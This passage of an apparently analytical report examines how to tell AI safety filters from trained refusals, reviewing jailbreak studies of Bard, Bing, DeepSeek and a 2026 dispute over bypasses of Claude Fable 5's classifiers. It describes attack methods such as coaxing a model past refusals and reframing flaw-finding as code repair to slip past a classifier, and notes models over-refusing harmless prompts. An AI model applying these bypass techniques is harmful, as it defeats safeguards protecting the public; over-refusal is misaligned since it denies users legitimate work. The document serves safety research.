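The chatbots' answers to a follow-up question may be better evidence than the order tests. When the researchers asked which policy they had violated, the GPT models explained, but Bard and Bing responded as if nobody had asked a forbidden question. A model that had written its own refusal would normally have it in the conversation and could discuss it. The apparent gap in Bard's and Bing's conversations suggests that other software had replaced or removed the exchange, although developers can also train a model to be evasive.

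Deng and colleagues then wrote new jailbreaks based on what they had inferred, and these succeeded about 14% of the time on Bard and Bing. That fits their theory but doesn't confirm it, because the new prompts also did better on OpenAI's chatbots, where the researchers had not inferred a keyword filter.

Server load and network delays are less of a worry, since repeated measurements average out most random variation. But repetition can't remove a delay that the experiment itself causes. If OpenAI suspects a user of violating its policies, it may delay the start of a reply while it runs more checks. In June 2026, an OpenAI help page said that a high volume of risky requests could temporarily trigger checks on every request an account sent to some GPT-5.6 models, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Someone repeating the MasterKey experiment from one account could therefore slow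 the replies to their own harmless baseline requests. A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still warns of delays but no longer mentions this cause, and it is unclear whether the practice changed too.

Fallbacks also delay replies. According to Anthropic, if a filter blocks a request to Claude before any text appears and a second model answers, the time before the reply starts includes the blocked attempt. In the MasterKey tests, blocks cut replies short, so a modern timing study would have to allow for both effects.

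### How the finding became "keyword filtering"

The paper's formal finding is that Bard's and Bing's filters "demonstrate capabilities for both keyword matching and semantic analysis". A test supports the claim about keyword matching, but none of the experiments isolates semantic analysis. That would require testing harmful text without obvious keywords and harmless text that contains them. The paper is also inconsistent, because its overview describes the same discovery as moderation of outputs "with keyword filtering" and omits semantic analysis.

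Shayegani and colleagues repeat the shorter version in their survey. They report that Deng and colleagues found moderation of outputs "through keyword filtering", and they extend the conclusion from two services to "LLM chatbots" in general. They keep some of the original caution at first, calling the keyword filter likely and adding that the services probably did not check inputs. A page later they drop that caution and contrast Claude's supposed input filter with Bing and Bard, "which use output content filters".

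The shorter wording that Shayegani and colleagues used was already in the paper, but the change still matters to anyone designing a defence. A keyword list and a classifier that analyses meaning fail on different inputs, so a reader who learned only of the keyword list would expect the wrong weaknesses. A bigger problem is that the survey presented the output filters as fact when neither Google nor Microsoft had confirmed anything. Deng and colleagues had written that their understanding might not match the real design, and they used words like "likely" and "seem" in their findings.

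### Answers that appear and then vanish

If a harmful answer appears on screen and then disappears, the model must have written it, so the request got past any input filter and the trained refusal failed. Whatever removed the answer acted after the model had started writing.

In *Involuntary Jailbreak*, Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025) report that several websites generated a complete response and then removed the unsafe content, typically within a few seconds. They mention these preliminary tests only in their closing discussion, give no counts, and say only that "perhaps" DeepSeek and OpenAI were among the services. But the observation matches DeepSeek's own description of a filter that can retract an exchange.

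These removals are hard to reconcile with the paper's larger claim that the attack may compromise "the entire guardrail structure". In the main experiments, more than 90 of 100 attempts on most leading models produced at least one unsafe answer. But on those websites, a safeguard was still working after the model had failed. To see both the failure and the removal, a researcher would need to record what the model wrote and check the page again a minute later.

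A keyword list, a trained classifier or a second language model could each remove an answer a few seconds after it appears, so an observer can't tell from the removal how the filter made its decision. Nor can the observer learn anything from it about answers that a service blocks before displaying them.

Stock refusal wording is weaker evidence of a hidden filter, because a model can also learn to repeat a sentence. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted their attack but also rejected harmless versions of the prompt, often with the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request." They interpret this as the models refusing too much, though a filter could also have inserted the sentence.

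### DeepSeek's app and its weights

Outsiders can compare DeepSeek's app with downloaded copies of its models. If the app withholds an answer that the downloaded model gives, the cause is probably a filter, a system prompt or a different version of the model. If a copy running without a filter or system prompt also withholds the answer, the refusal comes from the model's training. The app may also have a filter, but in this case the filter would have no answer to block.

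Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses DeepSeek to distinguish an app's filters from behaviour stored in the weights, and notes that outsiders can't observe this boundary in closed models. Lin also warns against the opposite mistake of treating RLHF as a removable filter around a neutral model. Preference training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

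Most of the research on DeepSeek concerns political censorship, which could likewise come from training or a filter. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in R1's own weights, so removing the app's filter would not make R1 answer freely. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor, and it censored 13.4% of them. They describe this rate as much lower than R1's, but some of the gap results from selecting prompts that R1 tends to censor. A fair comparison would also need prompts selected for V3, or prompts chosen without testing either model.

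*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, counting the words related to the question in each. In nearly all cases the reasoning contained far more of them. The paper suggests "internal filtering mechanisms or alignment constraints" as the cause, which leaves open whether a filter or training was responsible. Training alone could produce this gap, because a model can learn to reason about a protest and then leave it out of the answer. Reasoning also tends to repeat the question's terms, so some gap would appear even on harmless topics.

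These studies examine what DeepSeek's models leave out, so their percentages do not measure how well the models refuse to help with weapons or fraud. For those subjects, DeepSeek's own test with its filter on and off is much more useful.

### What services now tell the caller

Programmers can now often tell from the API response which safeguard acted, without timing replies. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal. A classifier that stops a reply produces the label "refusal", a failed input check produces a 400 error, and a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. This conflicts with the June 2026 guide by Bricken and colleagues, which also applied the "refusal" label to the model's own refusals. The newer page covers models released since that guide, so it probably describes the current API better, but researchers should record the raw response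 in case the meaning of a label changes again.

The field that identifies which filter caused a block has separate labels for cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The field can also be empty, which Anthropic's documentation describes as normal and permanent.

OpenAI's signals are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error "cyber_policy" can mean that the company has temporarily cut off an account after suspicious activity. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also mean that a classifier flagged the current request. A researcher who counted every error as a blocked prompt could count one suspension hundreds of times. The safeguards in the API also differ from those in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so results from one may not apply to the other.

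Google distinguishes a blocked prompt from a blocked answer, but its codes don't always identify the reason. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes one code for an unspecified reason and another, "OTHER", for everything not listed. A test with default settings may not test the model alone, even though Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters are off by default. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes further protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that apply to every prompt and response and that customers can't disable. Google calls these protections "built-in" but doesn't make clear whether they are part of the model or surround it.

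Microsoft's Azure service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, returns a 400 error listing the category of harm when it filters a prompt, and the label "content_filter" when it filters an answer. Customers can adjust these filters, so two papers that tested the same OpenAI model through Azure may have tested it with different safeguards. A third that used OpenAI's own API would have tested it with another set.

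| Service | Sign of a blocked prompt | Sign of a blocked answer | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Refusal" label or a 400 error | "Refusal" label, sometimes after partial text | The subject, when the field is empty |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | "cyber_policy" error | The same error partway through a reply | Whether the request or earlier activity caused it |
| Google | A block reason | A finish reason | What "OTHER" covers |
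| Microsoft | 400 error | "content_filter" label | Which settings the customer chose |

These signals let researchers distinguish filter blocks from trained refusals in many API tests, which Deng and colleagues could not do with Bard. They don't show a filter's threshold or what the model would have done with a blocked prompt. They also record only blocks, so when a harmful answer gets through, no label shows whether a filter checked it and missed it or was never active.

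An account suspension shows that someone or something was monitoring the account, but not which message triggered the suspension. Deng and colleagues, for example, excluded Ernie, a Chinese chatbot, from their first experiment partly because repeated failed jailbreaks got their accounts suspended.

A safeguard can also work without producing any of these signs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that this safeguard would not be visible to users and would not switch them to another model. Claude would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

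An outside tester would have seen a normal reply, with no error or missing text, and could reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at the task. To detect the safeguard, the tester would have had to compare many answers with those from a copy of the model that lacked it. Critics instead learned about it from Anthropic's system card, and after they objected, the company told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible.

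## The 2026 dispute over what was bypassed in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic described most of Fable 5's safeguards when it released the model on 9 June 2026, so outsiders had to guess much less than Deng and colleagues did with Bard. People still disagreed about which safeguards had failed. Within days a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got past the safeguards, and the US government restricted the model after a report by researchers at Amazon. In a study published the same year, researchers tried thousands of harmful requests on Fable 5 but did not separate the model's refusals from its filters' blocks.

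### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and so the same trained refusals. The main difference is that Fable 5 has a set of classifiers and Mythos 5 doesn't, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The fallback model in Anthropic's apps was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

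As a precaution, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets past a classifier should therefore usually get something from the margin, such as a list of simple bugs, rather than a working attack.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or sometimes requests whose purpose is ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. So someone could have got past Fable 5's classifiers without gaining anything dangerous.

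Most of the test results Anthropic published at launch were for the whole system. Outside hackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty. An outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Neither result shows how much of the resistance came from the model and how much from the classifiers. When Anthropic measured how far Fable 5 got with hacking tasks, however, it turned fallback off, so Opus 4.8's work could not be counted as Fable 5's.

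The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did better than the bounty hunters. Anthropic said in its launch post only that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's system card as saying that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. This result received far less attention than the two public claims, although it is probably better evidence that a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards.

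### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking chatbots, claimed to have "liberated" it by getting around its safety layer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents in the attack and posted screenshots as evidence. The model's answers covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the system prompt, but even a genuine leak would not show that any other safeguard had failed.

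Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which works on nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers were unaffected. The company added that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs, and that those it had written contained only general information that was already public.

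Fallback could easily explain the outputs from another model. If one of Pliny's requests triggered a classifier, Opus 4.8 would have answered it in a conversation that began with Fable 5. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't name the other model in its reply, as reported by SecurityWeek. The raw API responses would settle the question because they record which model answered, a detail that a screenshot can easily omit.

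Anthropic did not list psychological manipulation among the subjects for its classifiers, so an answer about it is evidence only about Fable 5's trained refusals. Anthropic did list chemistry, and at launch it meant to send most chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 itself wrote one of the chemistry answers, a classifier probably missed a request it should have blocked, even if the answer was no more useful than a textbook.

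Anthropic's reply depends on a narrow definition of "jailbreak". The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic soon afterwards published a broader definition, under which coaxing a model past its trained refusals is a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one.

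Even on Anthropic's account, Pliny probably defeated the trained refusal on some subjects. No public evidence shows that Pliny defeated the classifiers on a request that mattered. Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content, but outsiders can't check that review.

### The Amazon report

The second claim had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about it. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), White House officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could strip away the model's guardrails.

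On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security. Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They asked the models to fix the code instead, then took several manual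 steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

Moussouris concludes that this "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find, fix and test bugs this way every day. Anthropic agrees that the work was routine and defensive but still calls the technique a bypass. It also says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which sounds more worrying. But she and Anthropic may be describing the same scripts, since a test often has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched program to show that a patch works.

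Moussouris doesn't say whether the model or a classifier refused the first request. A classifier seems more likely. She mentions only Fable 5 refusing, and if Mythos 5 accepted the same request, the difference can't come from the weights, because the two models share them. This also fits Anthropic's account, which describes the blocked task as part of the safety margin, and Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier. The Amazon report is therefore mainly evidence about a filter, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a failure of Claude's safety training.

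Whether the filter failed depends on what it was meant to block. Anthropic's later list of categories puts fixing simple or known flaws under benign use, which the classifiers are not meant to block. Finding flaws that other tools can already find falls in the next category up, low-risk dual use, and Anthropic blocks a large share of those requests as part of the margin. But a model that fixes a flaw has usually found it first. Kahn (2026) points out in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses.

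The filter had therefore blocked information when users asked for it directly but let it through when they asked for a repair, which most people would call a bypass. Moussouris's stronger point is that closing this gap means interfering with ordinary programming, and she predicted that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders.

Moussouris was largely right about the drawback of blocking the reported technique. Anthropic's new classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defensive work now goes to a weaker model. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions.

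### The government's concern

The government has published little of its evidence. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Security Affairs reported that Anthropic complained the letter gave no specific national security rationale, and that the company worked out from conversations that the trigger was a jailbreak. Both accounts could be right if the letter named the users the government was worried about but not the technical problem.

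In a post summarised by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, argued that getting past Fable 5's protections could expose the advanced cyberattack abilities of Mythos. Anthropic had described Mythos as a cyber weapon that needed regulation, so in his view the company was responsible for fixing the weakness.

The first part of this argument follows from the design. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so an attacker who could reliably defeat Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5. Sacks worries about what the model could do without the classifiers, while Moussouris and Anthropic mostly discuss the output that got past them. To connect the two, someone would have to show that the Amazon technique, or another one, also works on the requests Anthropic most wants to block.

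The NSA may have had such evidence. Its reported view that someone could strip the guardrails away goes well beyond what Moussouris described. CNAS also refers to reports of jailbreaks by several companies besides Amazon. But nobody has published the NSA's tests, and the agency could hold this view without having carried out such an attack.

At least one official described the problem misleadingly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official says the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Mythos 5 doesn't have the classifiers that the Amazon technique bypassed. The official may have used "Mythos" loosely for the model underneath Fable 5, but a reader could take the remark to mean that Amazon had defeated safeguards on the restricted product.

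Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Such a review might have tested the claim more carefully. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In CNAS's account, Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and shut off access.

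### Could weaker models do the same?

As its main defence, Anthropic tested the examples in the Amazon report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that was not already widely available.

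Anthropic had an interest in this result because it could not sell its two newest models until the government lifted the controls. It also chose and ran the tests itself. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That would be valuable independent support, but the claim comes from Anthropic's own post.

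About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter, which Kahn describes. They argued that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could review code in much the same way. The signatories work for many companies, including some that compete with Anthropic. However, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence about what AI models can generally do than about this technique. Moussouris had read the report herself. Anthropic had approached her, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

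The comparison is limited because the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Other models might find these easily, particularly if their training data included descriptions of the known ones. The results therefore support Anthropic's statement that the report exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but they don't show what would have happened if someone had used the same technique on code with a subtle, undiscovered flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

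That experiment would have addressed the government's concern directly. Anthropic could have given Fable 5 programs with flaws that weaker models consistently miss, asked it to fix them, and counted how many flaws it found. Running Mythos 5 on the same programs would show how much capability the classifiers were still blocking. If Fable 5 found almost none of the flaws and Mythos 5 found many, the bypass was minor. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test like this.

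### Empty answers in the AI4I study

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), reports many more numbers, though its explanation of them is open to doubt. It compared Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (released in September) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using two kinds of attack on each model. In the search attack, another model writes many versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. The persuasion attack rewords the request once, without feedback.

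This gave 15,652 matched attempts for each model. An attempt counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a non-empty answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Confirmed jailbreaks, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Confirmed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
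| Search attack, non-empty answers only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion attack, non-empty answers only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

An empty answer looks more like one of the classifier blocks that Anthropic documents than a refusal by the model. Franco treats empty answers as refusals and concludes that Fable 5's advantage under the search attack is "largely a refusal-rate advantage". But Claude normally refuses in words. Opus 4.8 returned text in 91% of attempts, and the judges confirmed harm in fewer than 6%, so at least 85% of its attempts ended in text that did not count as a jailbreak. Much of that text was presumably refusals.

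The study is inconsistent about whether filters were present. According to its list of limitations, production safeguards, including output filters, "are not modelled" and would further reduce real-world success, but its conclusion describes the same models as tested in "hardened configurations". Every request went through one hosted gateway, a service that passes requests on to models, so the study tested a live service rather than a downloaded copy.

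The classifiers were almost certainly active on Fable 5, even if a researcher's analysis leaves them out. Bricken and colleagues explain that automated safety checks run on every request to the model. Using the model through another company's service doesn't necessarily avoid these checks, because AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents the same kind of empty response with a cybersecurity label.

Fallback to Opus 4.8 was probably off, since Anthropic leaves it off by default on the API. The cybersecurity results also suggest it was off, because Fable 5's success rate was 0.28% and Opus 4.8's was 9.24%. If Opus 4.8 had been answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, Fable 5's rate should have been closer to Opus 4.8's.

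Some of the empty answers may have been blocks, but the study doesn't report the data that would confirm this inference. A gateway can also return nothing because of a timeout, a technical error or a limit on the length of the answer. One such fault, a routing bug, halted one of the study's other attacks on Fable 5 partway through.

However, random faults are unlikely to explain most of the difference between the models. Dividing the overall success rates for the persuasion attack by the rates for non-empty answers shows that about 2% of Opus 4.8's answers were empty, compared with about 39% of Fable 5's. Both models were behind the same gateway, so only a fault specific to Fable 5 could produce a gap that large.

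The cybersecurity classifier can't account for all the empty answers. The study's percentages imply about 1,450 cybersecurity attempts per model, while Fable 5 returned nothing in almost 6,900 attempts. Even if the classifier blocked every cybersecurity attempt, more than 5,400 empty answers came from attempts on other subjects. Biology and chemistry requests could explain some of them. Anthropic's launch post also describes the classifiers as detecting jailbreak attempts, so they might have blocked some attempts because of the form of the attack rather than its subject.

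### Breaking the empty answers down by category

Adding the share of empty answers in each category to the study's results would help test this explanation. If the classifiers caused many of the blanks, that share should be very high for cybersecurity and much lower for subjects like insults or copyright. If the share for cybersecurity were about 44%, the average for all subjects, the low success rate would need another explanation.

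The result would also change how strong the underlying model looks. Fable 5 produced about four confirmed jailbreaks in 1,450 cybersecurity attempts. The table shows what those four would mean in the two cases, the first using the average share of empty answers and the second an invented share of 97%.

| Cybersecurity attempts that came back empty | Attempts answered | Jailbreaks among the answers |
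|---|---|---|
| 44% | About 810 | 0.5% |
| 97% | About 44 | 9% |

The study's figure of 0.28% is compatible with both cases. In the first, the model rarely complies with an attack even when it answers. In the second, it complies about as often as Opus 4.8, and the low figure is due almost entirely to the classifiers.

A breakdown would still be indirect evidence, because a model's trained refusals might also be stronger on cybersecurity. The raw responses would be better evidence if the gateway kept the label that Anthropic attaches to a block. Franco's software logs every attempt, so some of this information may already exist. If the gateway dropped the label, sending a few hundred of the same prompts directly to Anthropic's API would show how many are blocked and on which subjects. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, already reports a classifier's block as "content_filter",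 according to its documentation.

The filters also complicate the last two rows of the study's results. Franco infers from the search attack that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are about equally easy to break once they reply. But each model's percentage covers only the attempts it answered. Fable 5's classifiers may have removed most of the cybersecurity attempts, on which Opus 4.8 did badly, and left an easier or harder mixture. A fair comparison would include only the requests that all three models answered.

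In the same study, attacks that disguised requests with codes and fixed templates succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco suggests, without testing it, that modern safety training has largely closed these holes. This may be true, but a classifier that recognises encoded text or a familiar template would produce the same figures. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously because DeepSeek found, when testing its own filter, that ready-made templates made attacks easier to block.

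### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Franco found that persuasion attacks succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.42% against Fable 5, and calls this a genuine loss of robustness. If so, the newer model is easier to break with the attack that required the fewest resources in the study.

Anthropic changed its safeguards between the two tests. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1. These changes may explain part of the rise in non-empty answers from 56.1% to 76.4%, even if the models' own refusals stayed the same.

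They are less likely to explain the persuasion result. Fable 5.1's weakest subject was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of the matched attempts succeeded, followed by white-collar crime at 31.7%. Anthropic listed neither subject for Fable 5's classifiers. A change in training is a more natural explanation, so Franco's argument is probably stronger here than for the search attack.

The attacker also changed. A newer open model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, and it may have been more persuasive. Franco acknowledges this but gives reasons to doubt that it explains the whole gap. One reason given is that the difference under the search attack disappears once empty answers are excluded, but the study's figures without those answers are 9.74% and 12.07%, so the difference shrinks but remains. As Franco points out, running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. It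 would also be worth recording which safeguards were active during that run.

### A scale for severity

The Amazon dispute led Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to start work on a shared way of rating jailbreaks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft.

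Reviewers score a jailbreak on the four axes described in the first section: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but can't lower. If the score for capability gain is zero, the process ends and the finding is CJS-0.

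On this scale, the two sides disagree about the capability gain from the technique in the Amazon report. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the gain is zero and the technique is CJS-0. If the technique could uncover flaws that no other model can find, the gain would be high. Discoverability would also be high, because newspapers had described the method. The rating would then depend on an experiment that nobody has published.

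The draft does not require reviewers to record which safeguard failed, even when they raise the level because a jailbreak has no quick fix. Four days before Anthropic announced its axes, CNAS proposed a different set: universality, depth (whether a jailbreak works in one exchange or throughout a long task), the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread. That set also leaves out which safeguard failed.

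If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Pliny's jailbreak and Amazon's would both be rated CJS-0, although Pliny's got past trained refusals and Amazon's got past a classifier. An extra field for the safeguard that failed, with "unknown" allowed as an answer, would show developers that difference without changing either score.
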